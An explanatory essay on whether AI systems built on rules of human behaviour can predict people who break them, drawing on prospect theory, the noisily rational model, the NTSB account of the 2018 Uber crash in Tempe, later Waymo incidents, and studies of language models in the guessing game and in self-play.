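# Can an AI system built on rules of human behaviour reason correctly about people who break them?

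## Two kinds of rules, and three ways people depart from them

A human model is the part of an AI system that specifies how a person will act, given that person's goals, beliefs and situation. Driverless cars, game-playing programs, assistive robots and chatbots contain human models. Engineers wrote some of these models as equations, while others formed during training and have never been written out. Many are based on a rule of behaviour, such as "people obey traffic law" or "people pick whichever option serves them best".

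A self-driving car is on a city street, fifty metres from a zebra crossing. A man stands at the kerb beside the car's path, and his bus is pulling in on the far side. If the car predicts behaviour using the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, it will forecast that he will walk up the road first, so it can keep its speed. Anyone who has nearly missed a bus would expect him to run straight across. The rule is a good one for pedestrians to follow, but it predicts this man's behaviour poorly. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car whose software made no allowance for jaywalking killed a woman who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Whether a system built on such a rule can still reason correctly about people who break it depends on the kind of rule and how they break it.

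### Choosing well and behaving well

A rule of rational choice is a standard for getting what one wants, whatever that is. A rule of conduct is a standard for acceptable behaviour, such as a speed limit or the norm that people should split a windfall fairly. A person can easily break one kind of rule while following the other. If the road is clear and the next bus is an hour away, the man at the kerb serves his own goals best by running, so he chooses rationally even though he breaks the law. A woman who turns down a coin toss that would pay her $250 on heads and cost her $100 on tails breaks no law and offends nobody, but she gives up an average gain of $75.

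Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition of "rational", which can mean reaching the best outcome, reaching a decent outcome quickly, or deciding as a human would. They also recommend that designers not build machines that assume others are perfectly rational.

Rules of both kinds are normative, meaning they concern how people should act, whereas a descriptive account concerns how people do act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) makes the same distinction, between the choices people ought to be disposed to make and the choices they are disposed to make. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that a theory's failure to predict people's decisions doesn't settle whether they should follow it. Conversely, and more importantly for AI, the fact that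 a rule is sound advice is no evidence that people follow it.

### A sure 3,000 against a chance of 4,000

The simplest rule of rational choice is to take the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. The rule of maximising expected value favours the gamble, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 pounds. But 80% of the respondents chose the certain 3,000.

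A defender of human rationality could reply that the second thousand pounds usually matters less to a person than the first, so the calculation should use utility, a number for how much the person wants each outcome, instead of money. Expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. If utility is the square root of the amount of money, the sure 3,000 has a utility of about 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2, or about 50.6. On that assumption, the cautious majority chose correctly.

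That works for this choice but fails when a second is considered with it. Kahneman and Tversky also offered a 25% chance of 3,000 against a 20% chance of 4,000, which is the original pair with both probabilities divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, this change divides both expected utilities by four and preserves their order, so anyone who preferred the 3,000 before should still prefer it. But this time 65% chose the 4,000, and no utility function yields both majority choices. The economist Maurice Allais had raised the same difficulty in 1953. Few theorists now think expected utility adequately describes how people choose, though many still accept it as a norm.

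The respondents may not have been making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory captures all rational preferences. Either way, a system that used the theory to forecast their choices would have been wrong about four people in five.

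### Slips, habits and shortcuts

Some departures are random errors, as when a shopper reaches for the cheaper of two identical tins and grabs the other one. Across many shoppers these errors follow no pattern, so a model that assumes the rule will get some cases wrong, but the choice it predicts will still be the most likely one. An engineer can estimate how often people make such errors and include that rate in the model.

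A systematic deviation recurs in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. The preference for the sure 3,000 is one example. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarises the wider pattern, in which people tend to seek risk when a gain is improbable and avoid it when a gain is likely, and do the reverse with losses. A predictor that assumes people maximise expected value will keep making the same error about most people in such cases.

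One person's habits can mislead a predictor in the same way. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A predictor that assumes the shortest route plus random slips still forecasts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's slip as independent of the others.

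In a deliberate violation, the person knows the rule and breaks it for a reason. Traffic psychologists have long distinguished such violations from mistakes. The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, as *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* describes it, separates deliberate violations from errors (plans that go wrong) and lapses of attention or memory. A survey of pedestrians in China, *Exploring the Relationship between Attitudes, Risk Perceptions, Fatalistic Beliefs, and Pedestrian Behaviors*, classifies crossing diagonally to save time as a violation, and forgetting to look because one is thinking about something else as a lapse.

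Violations are common enough to matter. *Pedestrians' adherence to road traffic regulations on the N1 Highway in Accra* reports that 461 of the 1,856 people observed crossing the highway (24.8%) did not use the approved route. In interviews, 88.6% of those who crossed elsewhere said they did not feel safe, compared with 9.4% of those who used the footbridge. Most of those who crossed elsewhere therefore seem to have known the danger and crossed anyway. A predictor that assumes obedience would give a probability near zero to something that about a quarter of these pedestrians did.

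Yet a violation may be the easiest departure to predict if the system models what the person wants. The Accra investigators noticed broken fences in the median that made crossing easy. A model of people who want to save time would predict crossings at those gaps, while a model of law-abiding people who occasionally slip would scatter them along the whole road. The categories overlap, since someone who jaywalks every morning departs from the law both deliberately and systematically, but knowing why people break a rule is more useful to a designer than knowing only how often they do.

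### The noisily rational model

The usual allowance for human error is the noisily rational model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It gives every available action some chance, and better actions a greater one:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, U(a) is the utility of that action to the person, and exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions turns the weights into probabilities. β sets how reliably the person picks actions with higher utility.

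Suppose a woman values a cup of tea at 2 and a cup of coffee at 1. With β = 1, the weights are about 7.39 for tea and 2.72 for coffee, so she orders tea 73% of the time. With β = 3, she orders it 95% of the time. At β = 0, she is equally likely to order either drink, and as β goes to infinity, she approaches perfect rationality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out this limit. She also makes a mistake less often when it would lose her more value. If tea is worth 4 to her and β stays at 1, she orders coffee only 5% of the time, down from 27%.

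*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The model is attractive because it has a single parameter and one unexpected action doesn't invalidate it. It also carries over to new situations, since an engineer who knows what a person values can calculate a forecast for a new setting. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) counts this as the great strength of rational models in general.

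The noisily rational model also has a theoretical defence. A person may settle for an outcome that is good enough, falling short of the best by a certain amount on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* shows that the probability distribution over choices that fits this description, while assuming nothing else about the person, is the noisily rational one, with a lower β the further the person falls short.

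With the sure 3,000 back as an option, and utility measured in thousands of pounds, the gamble scores 3.2 and the sure sum 3.0. The model predicts that 55% of people will gamble if β = 1, and 88% if β = 10. Any positive β predicts that more than half will gamble, but only 20% did. An engineer who fits β to Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, allowing only values of zero or more, will therefore get zero, which implies that people choose at random. They clearly don't, since 80% of them chose the sure sum. This is misspecification, which means that the model's assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. More data of the same kind will not fix it. The engineer could instead change the utilities until the predictions match the data, but that may only move the error into the model's account of what people want.

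*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* identifies a further weakness in the noise term. The chance of an action depends only on how good the action is, not on how hard that is to work out. An obvious winning move in chess gets the same probability as one that takes an hour to find, if the alternatives are equally bad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative, in which people choose the option with the highest utility after each utility is randomly raised or lowered. These models would also rank the gamble higher, unless the random changes happened to favour the sure sum.

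### From the action back to the goal

Everything so far concerns prediction, which runs from a person's goals and situation to the action. Inference runs the other way, from the action to the goals. Ho and Griffiths call the corresponding models forward and inverse models, and the inverse model usually contains the forward one. Bayes' rule makes the link:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

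Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the woman in the café values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, a single order of tea raises the probability that she prefers tea from 50% to 73%. A second order raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If she then orders coffee, the probability falls back to 88%. A model without noise could not account for all four orders, because each hypothesis rules out at least one of them. But if she prefers tea and orders coffee every morning out of habit, the observer becomes more and more certain that she prefers coffee.

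People routinely make such inferences using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what others do. Ho and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants a burger, believes there is a burger joint down the street, and walks there. If the place closed yesterday and she hasn't heard, an observer with a theory of mind will still expect her to set off, because she acts on her belief even though it is false. The noisily rational model captures part of this ability, but its usual form leaves out habits, emotions and norms, which Ho and Griffiths say people also attribute to one another.

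### Base and post-trained language models

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Whatever model of human behaviour it has comes from training, not from engineers writing rules by hand. Training usually has two stages. A base model has only learned to predict text, much of which records people bluffing, sulking and changing their minds. A post-trained model has been tuned further towards responses that people approve of, typically by imitating good answers and then learning from raters who compare pairs of responses. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call post-trained models "aligned" and suspect that this tuning teaches them to predict "behavior that people endorse rather than behavior they exhibit".

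Tuning itself uses the noisily rational model. In the standard procedure, as Horter and colleagues describe it, a program learns a reward function, which scores each response, on the assumption that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response with a probability set by β and the gap between the scores. β is normally a fixed constant, so the procedure treats raters' mistakes as uniform noise, but some mistakes are systematic. Most people who are told that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most raters prefer the wrong answer, the reward function will score it higher.

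## The Uber test car and a pedestrian outside the crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was wheeling a bicycle across the road, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the central reservation forbade crossing there, though a pattern of red brick beside them looked like a footpath. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

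The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data and gives the fullest account of what the software did.

### The last six seconds

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used them to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. This is how it labelled the woman as the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph:

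| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
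| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so after most changes the software treated the pedestrian as a new object that wasn't moving. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the crash, it had kept the same label long enough to use her recent positions. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car, when she was actually walking straight towards the car's path.

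At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over.

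The car was designed to brake hard after the pause only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause probably mattered less than it appears to. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to an extra 5 m/s² of deceleration per second. Under that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car by roughly 8 mph, compared with the 4 mph it actually lost. The software needed to recognise the danger earlier, which required a better forecast.

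### From traffic rule to forecast

The software gave each object a goal based on its label and location. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either.

Traffic law requires vehicles to keep to their lanes and pedestrians to use crosswalks, and Uber's engineers had in effect turned these rules into predictions. The predictions are good for most road users. But Uber's list of goals did not include crossing the road midblock, whereas the noisily rational model gives even a bad action some probability.

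Bayes' rule shows why leaving a goal out is worse than rating it unlikely. Suppose a predictor gives a 1% chance that a pedestrian means to cross, and she then moves in a way that is 100 times as likely if she means to cross as if she doesn't. The chance rises to about 50%. If the chance starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever she does, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

If Uber's software kept labelling someone as a pedestrian, it could extend her observed movement to predict a midblock crossing, even without knowing her goal. But it never labelled the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian.

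The investigators' documents explain this in two ways. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study written for the investigation, the software failed to label her correctly because she was away from a crosswalk and its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". If that is right, the traffic rule affected what the software recognised as well as what it predicted.

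The final report repeats this explanation in its account of the facts, but its analysis attributes the mislabelling to the general difficulty of identifying objects. It lists the missing jaywalking goal as one of three reasons for the bad forecast, along with the wrong labels and the discarded track. On this account, adding only a jaywalking goal would not have saved her, because the software would have attached the goal to the pedestrian label, which she never received.

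The analysis is more convincing. A person walking beside a bicycle at night is hard to classify anywhere, and the system kept changing its label for her while she walked steadily across the road. But a traffic rule also contributed to the error. When the label stayed the same, the system assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes, so it predicted her path in the wrong direction.

Uber's staff knew that people jaywalk. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect it, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

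### The operator, the brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

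It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The Board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

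Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls the NTSB's choice of probable cause surprising, since the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. The criticism is strong, because a company makes a lapse like this likely when it knows its software cannot anticipate jaywalkers and relies on a bored person to catch them.

The car's factory safety system might also have prevented the death. Volvo had fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 simulations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. Thatcham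 Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

Given these results, the missing assumption can explain only part of the crash. Volvo's system needed only to detect someone on a collision course and brake, without working out why she was there. Uber's omission helped to produce a bad forecast, but the forecast was fatal only because Uber had weakened every backup safeguard.

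After the crash, Uber changed its software to treat crossing midblock as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's track when its label changed. It then used a September 2018 version to reprocess the sensor data from Tempe. Uber reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to prevent the crash. Because the version included several changes, the simulation cannot show how much the midblock goal contributed.

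Adding a goal by hand also works only for violations an engineer has thought of. The next person to break a rule might be a cyclist riding against the traffic or a driver reversing down a slip road. There are two more general repairs.

### Learning forecasts from recorded road users

Engineers can train a forecasting model on recordings of real traffic instead of writing down goals. The model typically takes in a map and the recent movements of everyone nearby, and produces several possible future paths, each with a probability. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the path each person actually took. If people in the recordings cut across the road to catch a bus, the model can learn to expect that, even if doing so is illegal.

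But violations are rare in most recordings. In June 2018 the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on about 150 metres of North Mill Avenue, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. The northbound lanes carried about 16,800 vehicles a day. The stretch's ten-year crash record listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries, so a model trained on crashes there would have learned nothing about people crossing.

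Rarity also weakens the training signal. A common training method penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one in a thousand people waiting at a kerb steps out midblock, but the model puts the chance at one in ten thousand. This error adds only about 0.0014 to the average penalty. Giving a 60% probability to a turn that drivers make half the time adds about 0.020, roughly fifteen times as much. Training therefore lowers the average penalty far more by correcting the harmless error about the turn than by correcting the dangerous one about the pedestrian.

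Developers can counter this by giving rare cases extra weight, or by adding staged and simulated ones. If they go too far, the model will predict that people who are only waiting are about to walk out, and the car will brake for them. Even if the model correctly predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will step out, the planner has to weigh that small probability against a very large harm, because a planner that considers only the most probable path will ignore it.

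A learned model's forecast also depends on data from the sensors and the labelling software. If Uber had given a learned model a new object with no history every few tenths of a second, that model would also have had little basis for a forecast.

### Planning for any possible movement

The other repair is for the planner to work out everywhere a person could reach in the next few seconds, and to keep the car out of any situation in which it might hit them. This requires no theory of what people intend. Jaywalkers need no special treatment, because where a person can physically go does not depend on traffic law.

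A short calculation shows the price. Suppose a pedestrian stands a distance d from the car's lane and can move at speed u, so that she could be in the lane after d/u seconds. A car travelling at speed v covers v × d/u in that time. If it brakes at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. To be sure that it can either stop short of her or get past before she reaches the lane, its stopping distance must be no longer than the distance it covers while she is on her way:

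v²/2a ≤ v × d/u, which simplifies to v ≤ 2ad/u

The limit on the car's speed is 7 m/s, or about 16 mph, if it brakes at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software allowed, and a pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s is one metre from the lane. At 30 mph the car would need nearly 13 metres to stop but would cover less than 7 metres before she reached the lane. If she stepped out when the car was 10 metres away, it could neither stop in time nor get past first. The true limit would be lower, because this calculation leaves out reaction time and the car's length.

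The permitted speed falls in proportion to the gap between people and the car's path. At 20 centimetres the limit is about 3 mph, and at zero the car may not move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, a cautious planner predicts a possible collision on every path, so the robot stays put, although a person would get through easily.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, who described the problem in 2010, argued that more precise forecasts of each individual would not solve it, because people in crowds make room for one another. When someone edges forward, the others respond, and a planner that treats the crowd as independent moving obstacles leaves this out. A planner with no human model therefore avoids false assumptions about pedestrians, but it also cannot count on the cooperation that gets people through crowds.

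Uber moved partway towards worst-case planning after the crash. It removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking even when this could only make a collision less severe, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and caution has far fewer drawbacks at lower speeds.

The two repairs suit different moments. A person could be almost anywhere several seconds from now, so a car needs some forecast of what people are likely to do if it is to make progress. In the last second or two before a possible collision, physics limits where a person can be, so emergency braking can respond to where they are going, whether or not they are allowed to go there.

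### Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

Driverless taxis no longer have an operator to catch the software's mistakes. Most of the recent evidence concerns Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. At that rate, something that happens once in a million miles happens about twice a week, so the fleet can regularly encounter behaviour that is rare in the training data.

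The closest recent parallel to Tempe happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone at about 8:30 a.m. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV to cross midblock, and suffered minor injuries.

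In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed would have more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. That estimate of 14 mph is Waymo's own, however, and depends on how quickly it assumes a person would react.

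In Tempe the car's sensors had detected the woman for more than five seconds, but in Santa Monica the car had no child to track until the last moment, so it needed to predict whether an unseen child might run out. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, noting that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would slow down for these reasons before seeing anyone in the road. For a child who starts a metre from the car's lane and runs at 4 m/s, the formula above gives a limit of about 8 mph, less than half the car's actual speed.

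There is less evidence about how the taxis handle drivers who break the rules. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's report to NHTSA on a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026. A car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front left of a Waymo taxi, and two of the taxi's passengers reported injuries. A better forecast may not have helped, since a car in traffic often has nowhere to go when another crosses the centre line.

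Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. In one other case, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over and steered into a parked car.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In effect, the law makes every driver plan for a child who runs across without looking. Self-driving taxis have themselves broken this rule. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped bus while students were getting off, and the agency judged that similar incidents had likely happened before.

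Waymo issued a software recall that December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a further inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency did so because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

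## Game-playing agents that expect people to play perfectly

In a game, each player's best move depends on what the others will do, and the others are making predictions too. Game theorists often assume that every player reasons perfectly and knows that the others do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An agent that plays its part of an equilibrium in effect models people as playing theirs. That model is wrong whenever they don't, though how much the error matters depends on the game.

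### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Each player in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher. If everyone works this out, the average can't exceed 66.7, so the target can't exceed 44.4. Another round of reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, and further rounds bring it toward 0. If everyone picks 0, they all tie, and anyone who switches to a higher number loses. This is the only equilibrium when players may choose fractions.

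Most people stop after a step or two. Researchers model this as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player guesses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects opponents to average 50 and guesses two-thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) notes that people's most common guesses in experiments are those of levels 1 and 2.

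The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the pioneering experiment in 1995, using groups of 15 to 18 students. Their average guess was 36.73. None of them chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10, according to *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025).

If 17 students guess 36.73 on average, the winning number is two-thirds of that, or 24.5. If a perfect reasoner joined them and guessed 0, the average would fall to 34.7 and the winning number to 23.1. Any student who guessed between 1 and 46 would then be closer to the winning number than the perfect reasoner. A level-2 player in the perfect reasoner's place would miss the winning number by less than two.

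But level 2 isn't always the right answer. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) compares Nagel's result with a newspaper contest in which 1,476 entrants guessed 18.91 on average. The winning number was about 12.6, so the level 2 guess of 22.2 would have been almost 10 too high. Nagel's students also guessed closer to 0 when they played again after seeing earlier results. To win, a player needs a descriptive account of the particular people in the game, including how much practice they have had.

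In the two-player version, however, two-thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower guess, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never lose. A player who sees this doesn't need to predict the opponent's guess. Yet Alekseenko and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at decision-making conferences chose 0.

### Language models in the guessing game

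Alekseenko and colleagues gave the game to five language models that were available in 2024 and 2025. They described the opponents in each prompt and collected 50 answers from each model for each of 16 versions of the game. The table shows the models' average guesses in three of the 18-player versions, beside the results for the people the prompts described.

| Opponents | People's average | Two-thirds of it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
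|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

The paper compares the models' guesses with people's average guess and concludes that the models are more sophisticated players. The third column is a better guide to whether they would beat people. By that measure, GPT-4o did well against Nagel's students and badly against the conference audience, while Llama's guesses were far too low for both.

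All five models adjusted to their opponents, guessing lower against people who had scored well on a test of careful reasoning than against people who had scored badly. Gemini's average guess fell from 24.9 to 0.4, which is probably too low, since even people at a game theory conference averaged 19.

A model's guess is only indirect evidence of what it expects other people to guess. A player who expects an average of 36.7 should guess 24.5, so GPT-4o's guess of 22.0 would fit a forecast of 33, and Llama's 2.8 a forecast of about 4. But this calculation assumes that each model gives the best reply to its own forecast, which it may not do. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a low guess could mean that the model forecast the students' guesses badly or that it imitated a student badly.

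*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in behavioural science, has separate tasks for predicting or simulating a person's behaviour and for making choices as a player. In the guessing game, for example, the model makes its own choices against recorded human players. This distinction matters just as much when models forecast bargaining and repeated games.

The low guesses may come from textbooks, which often present this puzzle with its answer of 0. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that in well-known games, language models retrieve published solutions instead of working through the game as a person would. Results from Alekseenko and colleagues, who rewrote the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, offer a partial check. With Nagel's students as opponents, the averages for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o changed by less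 than 1.5, GPT-4o mini's rose to 29, and Llama's fell to 0. So the result doesn't depend on the familiar wording, though a model may still recognise the puzzle in a new setting.

The two-player game provides stronger evidence. Against a first-year student, the five models' average choices ranged from 18.7 to 26.0, even though 0 could not have lost. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the models' explanations, and it found none that identified 0 as never worse than any other choice.

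Larger models tend to guess lower. In the same study, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) averaged 53 against Nagel's students, one with 70 billion averaged 34, and one with 405 billion averaged 18. The winning number was 24.5, so the first two guessed too high and the largest guessed too low. More capable reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a better result against people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite error, in which models reason at levels 0 to 1, less deeply than people do.

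Some 2026 research tests whether models can stand in for a whole group of people. Teo's working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes and concluded that a model's size sets its level of reasoning, which then stays fixed. Making the output more random reproduced some of the spread in human choices but not the mixture of reasoning that produces it. The evidence that models fail to change as play continues comes from a different game, about contributions to a shared pot, and all the models came from one family. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several companies on a set of games that includes two guessing games. It reports that the models behave alike in competition but differ in how much they cooperate.

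### Self-play and the two-player guarantee

Agents built for games often learn by self-play, which needs no records of human games. The agent plays many games against copies of itself, usually including earlier versions, and training makes the moves that led to good results more likely. Since the agent has only played against players like itself, it learns to play as if everyone plays the way it does. If training brings it close to an equilibrium, this amounts to assuming that everyone plays perfectly.

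Programs trained by self-play have nevertheless beaten leading human players at Go and poker. The reason is that these are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

A version of rock-paper-scissors used by Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, shows how the guarantee works. Rock beats scissors by 4 points to 0, the other two wins score 3 to 1, and a tie gives each player 2. The points always add up to 4, so the players' interests are still directly opposed. In equilibrium, a player chooses rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The average score is then:

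- against rock: ¼ × 2 + ½ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2
- against paper: ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2
- against scissors: ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2

The equilibrium player will average 2 points a round whether the opponent plays brilliantly, badly or at random. This guarantee doesn't depend on any belief about how people play, so a false belief does no harm here.

Equilibrium play does forgo some gains. A player who notices that an opponent always plays rock can choose paper and win every round 3 to 1, while an equilibrium player only ties with that opponent on average. Exploiting a habit requires an accurate model of the opponent, because a player who switches to paper scores only 1 if the opponent has switched to scissors.

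Zheng and colleagues compared people and six language models against two bots that followed simple rules. The first bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. On average, people beat the first bot by 6.3 points and the second by 24.7. The language models beat the first by 14.6 points but lost to the second by 15.6. An equilibrium player would on average have tied with both bots, doing worse than people did but better than the models did against the second bot.

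When players cooperate, one player's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which the agent moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch where it would get 3 if the person made their best reply. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 if the person replies correctly. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest score available.

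Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor get past each other if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but an agent that has learned to keep right by playing with copies of itself will bump into someone who keeps left. The person is following the other convention perfectly well. The noisily rational model allows for occasional slips, but that wouldn't correct the agent's forecast, because the person keeps left every time.

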